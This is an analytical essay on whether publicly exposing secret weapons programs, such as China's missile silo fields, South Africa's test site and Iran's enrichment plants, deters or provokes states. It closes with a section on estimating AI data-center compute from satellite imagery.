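U.S. officials now had to decide whether to reveal what they knew about Israel's nuclear program. Documents that Carnegie and Carson collected show that officials feared Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection or eventually want their own weapons. They also worried that countries as far away as India, Japan and Sweden would be less willing to give up the option of building nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost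 as dangerous as possession itself". In September 1969, Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would not test or announce a weapon, and the United States probably promised not to press it to disarm.

The secret lasted less than a year. In July 1970 the *New York Times* reported that the US government assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. No rush of new nuclear states followed. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, but it bordered nuclear-armed China and had fought a war with it in 1962. The officials who wanted secrecy might reply that the story didn't count as exposure because neither government confirmed it. They had expected leaks and hoped that enough doubt would remain to hold other countries back for five or ten years.

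That reply may be right, but it implies that the danger comes from official confirmation rather than exposure. On that view, Arab governments could tolerate an arsenal that most of them believed existed, as long as Israel didn't make them acknowledge it. Independent analysts can publish a good deal about such a program without ending that tolerance. They would do more harm if their evidence were so clear that neighbouring governments could no longer pretend to be unsure.

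### China's artificial islands

The public could see what China was building in the South China Sea. From late 2013, its dredgers piled sand onto seven reefs in the Spratly Islands, which several other governments also claim, and made about 13 square kilometres of new land. Every few weeks, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a program at a Washington think tank, published commercial satellite pictures that showed the reefs being turned into runways and harbours.

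China kept building after the pictures were published. In September 2015 President Xi Jinping said in Washington that China did not intend to militarise the islands. The following year, satellite images showed hangars sized for fighter aircraft, and then what looked like anti-aircraft guns. Beijing said it was entitled to defend its own territory. A critic could argue that exposure encouraged the build-up, since China had already lost any benefit of concealment. But three-kilometre runways take years to plan, and there is no sign that China made them longer because of the exposure.

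Defenders of exposure can reply that the neighbours were better off with the pictures. The Philippines had brought a case against China under the law of the sea, and the tribunal drew on satellite images when it ruled largely in the Philippines' favour in July 2016. China rejected the ruling and kept the islands, but the Philippines now had a legal judgment it could show to other governments, and China could no longer plausibly describe the islands as shelters for fishermen.

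It is harder to say whether the pictures also provoked a build-up on the other side. The US Navy sent a destroyer close to one of the islands in October 2015, after months of public argument about them. The navy could find the islands with its own aircraft, without a think tank's help, but the pictures may have made it harder for the White House to keep putting off the patrol. If so, exposure affected when a government acted, and perhaps whether it acted at all. Vietnam has since greatly enlarged its own outposts in the Spratlys, but it had garrisons on neighbouring reefs all along, so its government would have known about the dredging without satellite pictures.

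## China's missile silos: what publication changed after 2021

China has kept intercontinental missiles in silos since the early 1980s, but for decades it had only about 20 such silos. In the summer of 2021, analysts published satellite pictures of three fields where it was building more than ten times as many. The case is a better test of exposure than the missile gap because this time the evidence was public from the start. Ten weeks before the first pictures appeared, an American commander had told the Senate about new Chinese silos without giving locations or numbers, so it is possible to tell roughly what the pictures added.

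### Three fields in six weeks

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California had heard rumours that China was adding more than 100 intercontinental missiles. They found no missiles but did find 119 silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province, according to *What Are ‘Bouncy Castles of Death’ Doing in a Remote Chinese Desert?* (Webb, 2021). The team included Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, who later helped locate the missile base near Krichev. The Washington Post broke the silo story on 30 June in *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos* (2021).

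Builders had covered many of the holes with inflatable domes about 70 metres wide. The domes hid the digging but helped analysts identify the sites. Analysts already knew what a Chinese silo looked like during construction because the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, had found half a dozen at a missile training base near Jilantai in 2019. Two FAS researchers, Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, found the second field near Hami in Xinjiang. Roderick Lee of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute found the third, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. The dates and counts below come mainly from Kristensen and Korda (2021).

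| Field | Published in 2021 | Found by | Images | Building began | Silos estimated in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | 30 June | Middlebury Institute | Planet | March 2020 | 120 |
| Hami | 26 July | FAS | Commercial | February 2021 | 110 |
| Ordos | 12 August | US Air Force institute | European Sentinel-2 | April or May 2021 | about 40 |

Some of these numbers were projections. At Hami, the researchers could see work on only a few of the sites and inferred the rest from the outline of the grid. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, Lee counted 29 sites near Ordos, 13 of them under domes. He expected at least 30 to 36 silos because China's missile units usually deploy launchers in sixes or twelves. He used free images in which each pixel covers ten metres, so a dome as large as those at Yumen would be only seven pixels across. The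 three fields now have room for about 320 missiles, which implies that Ordos grew to about 90 silos.

### What Washington already knew

Admiral Charles Richard ran US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. On 20 April 2021, ten weeks before the Yumen story, he told the Senate in his written *Statement of Charles A. Richard* (2021) that China was deploying silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles "on a potentially large-scale". He gave no locations or numbers. Work near Yumen had been under way for a year, so he was very probably referring to that field.

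His command was also getting a steady flow of secret intelligence on China, so its planners can't have learned much about the silos from the newspapers. Dickstein (2021), in *STRATCOM commander calls on Congress to update US triad*, reported that Richard had just barred intelligence more than a month old from briefings on Chinese nuclear weapons, because it was probably out of date.

The public learned far more. American officials had said for several years that China would at least double its stock of warheads, but Kristensen and Korda complained that the officials gave no details to support this. TWZ's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* (2021) reported that the silo pictures seemed to convince some people who had doubted the Pentagon's estimates. By contrast, President Eisenhower could not use secret photographs to calm Congress in the 1950s.

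The Pentagon had avoided this problem the year before. Erickson (2020), in *Beijing Blockbuster! Pentagon's 2020 Report Underscores PLA Progress Toward Parity*, quotes its forecast that China would expand its silo force. The Pentagon cited commercial images of the Jilantai base, which anyone could buy, so officials could support the forecast without revealing what their own satellites had seen. In August 2021 Richard asked people who enjoyed looking at commercial images to keep going, and added, "Normally we pay people to do it." But when Heinrichs asked him that month, in *A Conversation with Admiral Richard*, to confirm the three fields, he said that his command only reads intelligence and that others would have to confirm them.

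Good Authority suggested that Washington kept quiet partly to avoid pressure for confrontation. This explanation fits Strategic Command poorly, since Richard seems to have welcomed that pressure, but it may fit the White House better.

### The American response

Richard had called China's expansion "breathtaking" in April testimony (The Washington Times, 2021). He repeated the word on 12 August in his *Address to the Space and Missile Defense Symposium on China's 'Strategic Breakout'* (2021). This time he added the phrase "strategic breakout" and could cite new evidence, commercial pictures of two fields with nearly 120 silos each. He called the breakout "cause for action" and said the coming Nuclear Posture Review, in which each new administration sets its nuclear policy, was an ideal place to respond.

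In the same speech, Richard discussed commercial images that had just shown a new tunnel at Lop Nur, China's old nuclear test site. He called this a reminder that China "has an active nuclear testing program". The images couldn't show that, and China's last announced nuclear test was in 1996.

Others soon argued for more American warheads. Matthew Kroenig, a former Pentagon adviser, wanted the Pentagon to study whether its stockpile was large enough. Geist (2021) replied in *China's missile silos don't require new arms race* that the demand on American warheads would be heavy but manageable. If the third field grew to match the others, there would be about 350 silos. American planners have traditionally aimed two warheads at each silo in case one fails, so they would need about 700 of the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed.

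Geist also noted that it hardly mattered to American planners whether China filled the silos. Unless they could tell which ones held missiles, they would have to target them all. At two warheads per silo, today's 320 silos require 640 warheads. If China had loaded 100 silos and the Americans knew which, they would need only 200. So pictures of empty silos can increase the number of warheads a rival thinks it needs. Pictures that showed which silos were loaded would reduce that number, but they would also make China's missiles much easier to destroy.

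The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 did not recommend a larger US arsenal. It projected that China would have at least 1,000 deliverable warheads by the end of the decade, a forecast that came from US intelligence rather than published pictures. It also cancelled a planned nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, which Congress later revived.

Congress paid more attention to the silos. In December 2021 it passed a law requiring Strategic Command to report if China overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles, their launchers or the warheads on them. In January 2023 the command reported that China had more launchers. That count included silos, many still empty, and senior Republicans used it to argue for a larger American force. The pictures probably helped bring about the law, since it passed only a few months after them, but the command based its report on the government's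 own count.

In October 2023 a bipartisan commission on America's strategic posture recommended preparing to put more warheads on existing missiles, partly because the Chinese build-up had created more targets, most of them presumably silos. The commissioners had received classified briefings, so they did not depend on commercial images either. In June 2024 a White House official said that the United States might need to deploy more nuclear weapons in the coming years if its rivals' arsenals kept growing. New START expired in February 2026, which removed the legal limit that Richard had complained about.

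### China's response

The Chinese government at first said almost nothing. On 30 July 2021 its foreign ministry told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation at Hami (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*). Major state media suggested that the silos were windmills and that the United States was demonising China. In 2023 the defence ministry accused the Pentagon of exaggerating and sensationalising "the nonexistent", but it did not explicitly deny that the fields existed.

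Hu Xijin, who edited a large state-owned tabloid, said more directly that China should treat "nuclear deterrence as the cornerstone of its national security", as quoted in The Globe and Mail's *China is building hundreds more missile silos, U.S. warns* (2021). Hu had already called for 1,000 warheads in May 2020, more than a year before the first silo field became public, so his statement is weak evidence that exposure provoked a build-up.

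China kept building silos. The Pentagon thought China completed at least 300 in 2022, according to Breaking Defense, and in December 2025 it reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. Outside analysts again knew less than the government. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that his team regularly watches the fields with commercial satellites but had not found enough evidence to confirm the loading. He thought the Pentagon might be relying on human sources or intercepted signals.

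Publication can't have caused China to start the three fields, because work on all of them began before 30 June 2021. It might have affected their size. Ordos more than doubled from the first estimate, but it was only about three months old when Lee found it, and Kristensen and Korda had expected that it might grow. Exposure also didn't persuade China to stop. This matches the earlier model, in which a state that cares a lot about a secret program continues it after others reveal it.

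In 2026 Beijing began to talk about the build-up. On 31 July the Russian state outlet RT (2026) reported that China had admitted expanding its nuclear missile facilities, which it described as able to withstand an attack and support a counterattack. In September, five years after the pictures became public, China acknowledged for the first time what the desert silos hold, according to Jutarnji list's *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026).

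### Did China want the fields seen?

Some analysts think China meant outsiders to find the silos. Each of the first two fields covers about 800 square kilometres of open desert, with silos roughly three kilometres apart in a grid. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025) adds that Hami is close to a "re-education" camp already under international scrutiny. A silo is also hard to hide from a rival with satellites, and it deters partly because the rival knows it is there.

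But if China wanted to advertise the silos, its denials were odd. The institute suggests two explanations. President Xi Jinping may have been making nuclear policy with little advice from China's experts, so that nobody reconciled the construction with China's public statements. Or China may have planned to unveil the fields once they were finished, but the analysts revealed them first.

Events since 2025 give some support to the second explanation. At a parade in September 2025, China showed a missile canister marked DF-31BJ. Korda thinks the J stands for *jing*, a word for "well" that the Chinese military uses for silos. The official acknowledgement came a year later, after China had probably loaded at least 100 missiles. But Beijing may have decided that denial had become pointless.

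China's planners must have known that American spy satellites would count the silos, and they may have been content with that. Newspaper coverage was less convenient, because China had always said that it kept a minimal arsenal and stayed out of arms races. By building the silos where satellites could see them but denying the build-up in public, China could have deterred the United States without having to defend the build-up to everyone else. This explanation is a guess, but it doesn't assume that the Chinese government was confused.

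### How each side read the other's motives

*What's Driving China's Nuclear Buildup?* (Zhao 2021) is one of the best early accounts of how the two countries understood the silos. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert then based in Beijing, thought China's leaders saw Western criticism over human rights and democracy as an excuse to contain a rising power, and had concluded that the West would stop only when it accepted China's strength as beyond doubt. On this view, a larger arsenal would make rivals more restrained. Xi had told the military in March 2021 to speed up work on strategic deterrence, again before anyone published the pictures.

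Many American officials drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that China wanted the weapons to coerce others. Richard said in Huntsville that it did not matter why China was building them. He told Heinrichs that it did matter "a little bit", but he dismissed the common Chinese explanation that American missile defences threaten China's ability to retaliate. He said the Chinese "can do math just as well as we can" and could see that those defences were too small for that.

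Zhao described long-standing Chinese worries about missile defences and precise conventional weapons. But he has pointed out that if these were the main reason for the build-up, Beijing had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. Beijing stayed silent, so Americans supplied a motive themselves.

The pictures could not settle the argument about China's motives or, at first, what it was building. Lewis and James Acton thought that China might move a small number of missiles among many silos, so that an attacker would have to hit every silo. The State Department expected a much larger force. *China's Silos* (Cameron 2021) compares this disagreement with American arguments in the 1970s over whether Soviet missiles were accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos. The evidence on Soviet accuracy allowed either answer, and people tended to pick the one that suited their general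 view of the Soviet Union.

Acton said that firm evidence of China making more material for warheads would change his mind, and Cameron praised him for saying so. Some evidence has since appeared. China is building two reactors at Xiapu that could produce weapons-grade plutonium, and commercial images suggest that the first may be running. China's stockpile has also grown from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 600. This counts against the idea that China was only protecting its old, small arsenal. The worst case of 2021, in which every silo soon held a missile with several warheads, did not come true either. If the Pentagon is right that China had loaded a little over 100 silos, as many as two thirds were still empty more than four years after the discovery.

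### Did publication feed a build-up?

The evidence that publication fed China's build-up is weak, because the construction, Xi's instruction and Hu's campaign all came first. State media presented the pictures as a sign of American hostility, which may have strengthened support for a larger force. But this seems unlikely to have been decisive, since China's leaders barely let the public hear about the silos.

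In the United States, publication helped people who wanted more weapons by giving them a large number and a striking picture. But the public would probably have learned of the silo fields anyway in November 2021, about four months after the Yumen story, when the Department of Defense (2021) published its annual report on China. That report described a large-scale expansion of China's nuclear forces and mentioned the new fields, but with less detail and no pictures to check. Later American steps towards a larger force relied on official intelligence and were also a response to Russia. Publication may have made those steps easier to defend in Congress, but it probably didn't change what military planners asked for.

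Publication improved the American debate in some ways. Knowing the number of silos let Geist estimate how many warheads they might require, and people who distrusted the Pentagon could examine the satellite images themselves. But Kristensen and Korda feared that most readers would use the discovery to confirm what they already believed, and much of the early reaction was consistent with that fear.

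China had no comparable debate. Zhao wrote that several Chinese security experts had asked him privately whether the silos were really windmills, and seemed surprised when he said that perhaps they were not. These experts might have warned their government how the build-up looked to the United States. Foreign analysts had published the facts, but Chinese experts either did not believe them or found them too sensitive to discuss.

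Exposure may have helped most by making it harder to imagine that China had still more hidden silos. In August 2021, after three discoveries in six weeks, Richard told Heinrichs that it would be unwise to assume China was done, and asked, "what is the next thing that we're going to find?" Faust (2022), in *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, studied what the three sites had in common so that others could search for a fourth. Korda's 2026 account still lists three. Failure to find a fourth field is weaker evidence than a discovery would be, but five years of searching has made a large hidden field much less likely.

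### Finds from 2025 and 2026

Outside researchers have since turned to other parts of the program. In 2025, Renny Babiarz of Open Nuclear Network and researchers at VERTIC, a British verification group, found that China was overhauling and expanding the plants that make warhead components. The nuclear test site at Lop Nur was also growing. Korda thinks China may be planning to improve its warheads, build more of them, or both.

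These finds had less visible effect than the discovery of the silos. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing because other countries had testing programs. Years of pictures from Lop Nur may have made that claim easier to believe, but he did not cite them. The finds did not bring negotiations closer either. In November Trump said that he might be working on a denuclearisation plan with China and Russia, but a draft Pentagon report said there was "no appetite from Beijing" for such measures, according to Taiwan News (2025).

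In May 2026 a Reuters team found launch pads and a wide network of other military sites near the silos (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026). Their story, *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, came out two months before China admitted expanding its missile facilities. The story may have prompted the admission, but no public evidence connects the two.

That July, independent and official estimates of China's arsenal were close. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated about 600 warheads, with more in production. The Pentagon had estimated a total in the low 600s through 2024 and thought production had slowed, though it still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The gap had been much wider five years earlier. The Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated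 350 in 2021. Because the independent estimate was higher, independent analysis had not been making China look weaker than the U.S. government thought it was.

Another find that month suggested that new silos are not always built for nuclear missiles. Eli Tirk, of the same Air Force institute as Lee, described a new kind of launcher at Jilantai that can probably fire several missiles at once. According to InternetUA, he estimated from the images that its shafts were between 6.4 and 11.8 metres deep, too shallow for intercontinental missiles. Almost all of China's missiles of that size are conventional, so Tirk thought these would be too. The main structures were nearly complete in December 2022, but more than three years passed before anyone outside government published them.

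## The case that exposure drives programs into deeper secrecy

Some states have responded to exposure by hiding their next site better, although China went on building silos in open desert after analysts published pictures of them. An exposed state learns from the publication that someone saw its site, and often how. If the state then hides better, outsiders will find less of what it builds later and their estimates will become less certain, so analysts who publish may gain knowledge now but lose it later.

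Open-source analysts are especially likely to reveal how they found something, because their explanations are part of why readers trust their work. For example, the team that located the Krichev base named the features of the rebuilt railhead that helped identify it. But these analysts mostly reveal what commercial satellites can see, which any government can learn by buying the images.

Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a hidden site, and would find such a site 60 percent of the time. If it searches and finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9 percent. If better concealment has cut the detection rate to 30 percent, the same failed search leaves the chance at about 15 percent. Better concealment therefore makes a failed search less reassuring, which matters most to a planner who prepares for the worst case.

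But hiding also takes money and time. If the state builds ten poorly hidden sites, the monitor finds six and misses four. If careful concealment limits the state to five sites, the monitor finds 1.5 on average and misses 3.5, so it finds a smaller share but also misses fewer. With six well-hidden sites it would miss 4.2, slightly more than with the ten poorly hidden ones. So the strength of the argument depends on both how well hiding works and how much it slows a program.

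### South Africa, 1977

In the summer of 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site at Vastrap, in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) reports that a private message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, reached President Carter on 6 August, and that an American satellite confirmed the find. On 19 August the US secretary of state explained the American evidence to South Africa in *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* (Vance, 1977).

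The discovery became public within about two weeks. Carter discussed the site at a press conference, and the South African Embassy in the US (1977) reported this home by telegram on 23 August. By the end of the month, a newspaper story headlined *S.A. action eases East-West strain* attributed the discovery to Soviet and American satellites.

South Africa abandoned its preparations. Kelley (2020), who inspected the program in 1993 for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that the preparations were for a rehearsal rather than a nuclear explosion, because the country did not yet have enriched uranium for a bomb.

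The weapons program continued. The government was embarrassed by its civilian scientists' poor security, so it gave the weapons work to a state arms company. By about 1980 the work had moved to a new plant several kilometres away, with stricter security. Eight months after the discovery, American analysts wrote in the Director of Central Intelligence's *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were "still far from certain" what South Africa was doing, though they correctly expected it to keep developing weapons. A 1983 CIA report, which Richelson obtained, shows that the United States had no direct intelligence on the weapons program's development after August 1977. South Africa built two prototype devices in that time.

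This is close to what the argument predicts. But the United States had not known much before 1977 either. Five years after South Africa announced its method of enriching uranium, the United States could not say exactly how it worked. Outsiders also did not lose sight of the program altogether. Most analysts in the 1980s assumed it existed, and in 1984 the CIA believed South Africa had stockpiled parts for several devices.

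The move to a more secure plant may also have slowed the program. In Kelley's account, the engineers there understood manufacturing and security but not physics, and a safety defect kept them from finishing a usable weapon between 1982 and 1988. When they later tried to design a more advanced weapon, they had to learn skills that staff at another South African arms plant already had. Two people at that plant worked out what the engineers were doing and began to speculate about it publicly, so the government briefed them and ordered them to keep quiet. Kelley thinks the experienced plant would have been the better choice scientifically. Secrecy probably made it harder for the engineers to find help, though it did not cause the safety defect.

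A weapon that nobody suspects can't deter anyone, which limits how thoroughly a state will want to hide it. South Africa planned to deter enemies first by keeping them guessing, then by telling the United States about its weapons, and finally by testing one.

### India, 1995 and 1998

In late 1995 American satellites detected activity at India's nuclear test site at Pokhran. The United States again raised its concerns privately first. Burr (2013) recounts from declassified documents how Ambassador Frank Wisner showed a satellite photograph to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire. The State Department wanted no public statement, but the *New York Times* published the story on 15 December, after its reporter followed up a lead from a proliferation expert outside government. American officials then worried about how Pakistan would react. Carnegie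 and Carson found similar worries about publicity among officials in other cases.

India did not test. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) reports that many observers credited the American protest. The CIA told Congress that India had probably held back because a test would have damaged its foreign relations and discouraged investment, according to *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998). But Burr thinks that Rao had approved the preparations without intending to go through with the test, partly because he was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. If so, India probably would not have tested even without the exposure.

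In May 1998 India's new government under Atal Bihari Vajpayee carried out several nuclear tests that American intelligence did not predict. Burr writes that India had learned from 1995 and earlier episodes and concealed its preparations far better. Best says only that the American protest may have shown India what US intelligence could see. India probably learned more from the photograph that Wisner showed in private than from the newspaper story, because the photograph came from American satellites. A state can therefore learn from an exposure even when it is kept private, and a published commercial picture may give away less.

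American analysts also made mistakes. The new governing party had promised in its manifesto to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal, but Indian leaders assured American officials that they would do nothing hasty. Many analysts also thought a test would be irrational. Satellites passed over Pokhran regularly but did not watch it constantly. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA director, found that the agencies collected more images than they could study and left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". According to Burr, satellite images could have given early warning in 1998 if anyone had analysed them in time. The National Security Archive suggests that the apparent success of 1995 may also have contributed to the failure, because analysts had seen India pull back before.

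India had already surprised the United States with its first nuclear test, in 1974. Two years before that test, the State Department's intelligence bureau had predicted that India could prepare one undetected, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. Satellite pictures were hard to read even in 1995, when one American analyst called the situation at Pokhran "clear as mud".

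Even if the 1995 protest was the reason the United States had no warning in 1998, it may still have been worthwhile, because it might have delayed a test by more than two years. Best notes that a warning in 1998 would not necessarily have let Washington stop the tests, so it would have been less valuable than it seems.

### Natanz and Fordow

The exposure of Iran's nuclear program was public from the start. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named a secret nuclear site at Natanz at a press conference in Washington. That December, a Washington research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, published commercial satellite pictures of the site and identified it as a uranium enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors visited two months later.

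In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been secretly building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that Western governments already knew.

Fordow looks like a response to the exposure of Natanz. Iran said it wanted a protected reserve in case someone attacked its other nuclear sites. So exposure may have mattered more because it made Natanz a known target than because it taught Iran how to hide. But American intelligence had reportedly found Natanz before the press conference that exposed it, and the United States might have bombed the site or confronted Iran over it even if nobody had made it public.

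Iran had also kept Natanz secret before anyone exposed it, so it hardly needed exposure to push it into secrecy. Fordow became public before it began enriching uranium, and American officials said they had known about it for several years before the announcement.

Hiding Fordow also seems to have limited its size. Iran planned about 50,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for Natanz, but only about 3,000 for Fordow. American officials said that even this smaller number could produce enough uranium for a bomb or two a year. Digging deeper isn't always an attempt at secrecy, because a mountain protects a plant from bombs whether or not an enemy knows about it. Satellites can still photograph the construction outside, as they have at Pickaxe Mountain.

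### China's databases

A government can't shut down a foreign satellite company, but it can restrict access to databases at home. In the spring of 2023, overseas users lost access to several Chinese sources that researchers had used to study the country's technology and armed forces.

| Service | What overseas users lost |
|---|---|
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), an academic portal | Theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data |
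| Wind, a financial data provider | Company registration records |
| Qichacha and Tianyancha, company databases | Company registration records |

Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) dates the CNKI cut-off to 1 April and says the portal holds an estimated 90 percent or more of China's scholarly publications. The company restrictions had gaps, as more than ten overseas users told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that they could still reach Wind's other data. The Wall Street Journal also reported limits on access to patents and procurement documents, according to investingLive.

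The evidence that American research prompted the restrictions comes mainly from that same Wall Street Journal report, which other outlets repeated. The report said that studies based on public information had alarmed senior Chinese officials. Schneider and Zhang (2023) write that the studies covered links between China's civilian and military research, the army's purchases of computer chips, and a state program for recruiting scientists. BNN Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* lists the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the sources of the studies.

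CNKI gave a different reason, telling the University of California, San Diego, that it had to "conduct assessments in compliance with the law", according to Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study. Here's why*. China's internet regulator had opened a security review of CNKI in June 2022. The Georgetown center confirmed in CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese* that its access had changed in March, but many university libraries' access had changed too. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) reported that China was also restricting information with little connection to military research, including youth unemployment figures. The Journal described a wider campaign to control narratives about China. If the Journal's report is right, the American studies probably hastened the database limits,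 but China might well have imposed some of them anyway.

The losses to researchers are better documented than the motive for restricting access. A US congressional commission had cited the company database Qichacha in reports on China's space capabilities and corporate social credit system, and another research group had used it to study arms trade between China and Russia. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) points out that much of this work became hard to verify once Qichacha required a Chinese phone number. Readers without one could no longer look up the company records themselves and had to trust the analyst.

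Data brokers filled some of the gap. But Datenna, one of the brokers Axios describes, focuses on US government clients, so officials may still have access to some information that the public has lost. The restrictions also hurt people with no connection to weapons research. In Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*, a scholar describes relying on CNKI and a database of old tabloids to write a dissertation without fieldwork in China.

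If the Journal's account is right, this case fits the argument better than the nuclear ones do, because the researchers cited their sources and China then closed some of those sources to everyone abroad.

### What secrecy lets researchers try

Secrecy may change what a program does as well as how much outsiders can see. Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, argue that secretive institutions pursue riskier ideas than open ones. In their model, a researcher has an idea that needs a pilot study, and a manager decides whether to develop the result. If a step causes trouble, whoever approved it suffers most of the political damage and the other person suffers less. The manager must also approve the pilot in an open institution, but in a secretive one the researcher can run it without asking and seek approval for development only if it works.

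Suppose, with invented numbers, that a promising result would be worth 10 to each of them. Whoever approves the pilot loses 2, and developing the result takes 4 from the manager and 1 from the researcher. The manager stands to gain 10 − 4 = 6 from a successful pilot, and will approve it only if its chance of success is at least 2/6, or 33 percent. The researcher stands to gain 10 − 1 = 9, and will run it in secret if the chance is above 2/9, or 22 percent. An idea with a 25 percent chance therefore gets tried only in the secretive institution. The manager may prefer not to ask what the researcher is doing, because knowing would mean having to stop it or share more of the blame.

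One of their examples is Corona, the satellite that helped disprove the missile gap. The secretary of the Air Force refused to start serious development and would not let the designers build even a mockup without his approval. Officers then planned to cancel the project publicly and restart it in secret under the CIA. Their other example is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for mind control, in which researchers gave people LSD without their knowledge. It produced nothing useful, which fits the model's prediction that secret research will lead to more failures as well as some radical successes.

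Joseph and Poznansky study secrecy inside American agencies, including secrecy from a researcher's own superiors. They argue that agencies keep secrets from their own staff partly to protect those secrets from foreign spies. A state that tightened security after an exposure might therefore supervise its researchers less and end up with more dangerous projects. This is plausible, but neither of their cases began because a rival exposed something, and South Africa's stricter secrecy led to a few simple weapons, most of them years late.

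### The programs nobody found

It is hard to test the claim that states which hide better after exposure usually get caught anyway, because the historical record includes only the sites that outsiders found, such as Fordow. If ten states each hide a site and outsiders find four, the record contains four failures of concealment and no successes, just as it would if the other six sites did not exist.

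One way to reduce the problem is to study programs that governments later opened themselves. In 1993, after South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons, President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program and invited the IAEA to check. The inspectors confirmed his government's account of the weapons but missed a promising centrifuge program, which Kelley learned about years later. At one plant, their hosts had refused to show them a workshop that used a technique also used to make enrichment centrifuges. The centrifuge program's equipment and documents have since disappeared. The IAEA also lost most of its own records of the visits, and a clerk destroyed some that had turned up in 2008.

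The record also leaves out states that gave up on a secret plant because they expected someone to expose it. Nobody knows how many such states there are, and they would have little reason to admit they had considered one.

The problem is probably worse for small sites than for large ones. Analysts would probably have found a fourth large silo field in China by now, and large AI data centers are similarly hard to hide. But satellite searches could not rule out a workshop like the one the inspectors never saw.

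## What outsiders can and cannot learn about an AI program

Anyone can buy satellite pictures of a large AI data center, and researchers have become fairly good at estimating how much computing it can do. But a government that worries about a rival's AI program mainly wants to know what the program can do and what it is for, and both are hard to tell from pictures. Exposing a data center may therefore do little to reassure a rival, even if facts generally calm rivals.

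### From a building site to an estimate

Epoch AI's public database now covers 96 AI data centers. Epoch measures each one mainly by its AI compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, which lets researchers compare sites that use different chips.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers find data centers and produce numerical estimates about them. They usually hear of a site from the news, a company announcement or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

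Outsiders tell a data center from a warehouse by looking for cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. They can also use the cooling equipment to make a first estimate of the building's power use, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated that these could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A calculation from the towers' water flow, which was listed in a permit, gives about 212 megawatts.

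OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a good example of the whole calculation because the researchers had six sources of data on its power, including company reports and estimates from the cooling equipment and the chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. The other rows of the table come from applying Epoch AI's usual ratios to that figure, assuming that the building holds Nvidia B200 chips drawing 1.2 kilowatts each.

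| Step | One building at Abilene |
|---|---|
| Total power | 147 MW |
| Power for computing equipment (total divided by 1.4) | 105 MW |
| Number of chips (1.2 kW each, plus 74% for servers, network and other equipment) | about 50,000 |
| AI compute (2.5 H100-equivalents per chip) | about 125,000 |
| Cost ($38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment) | about $4 billion |

Epoch AI puts the whole site at 824 megawatts of computing equipment and about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. When the researchers don't know which chips a site has, they infer the type from what its owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

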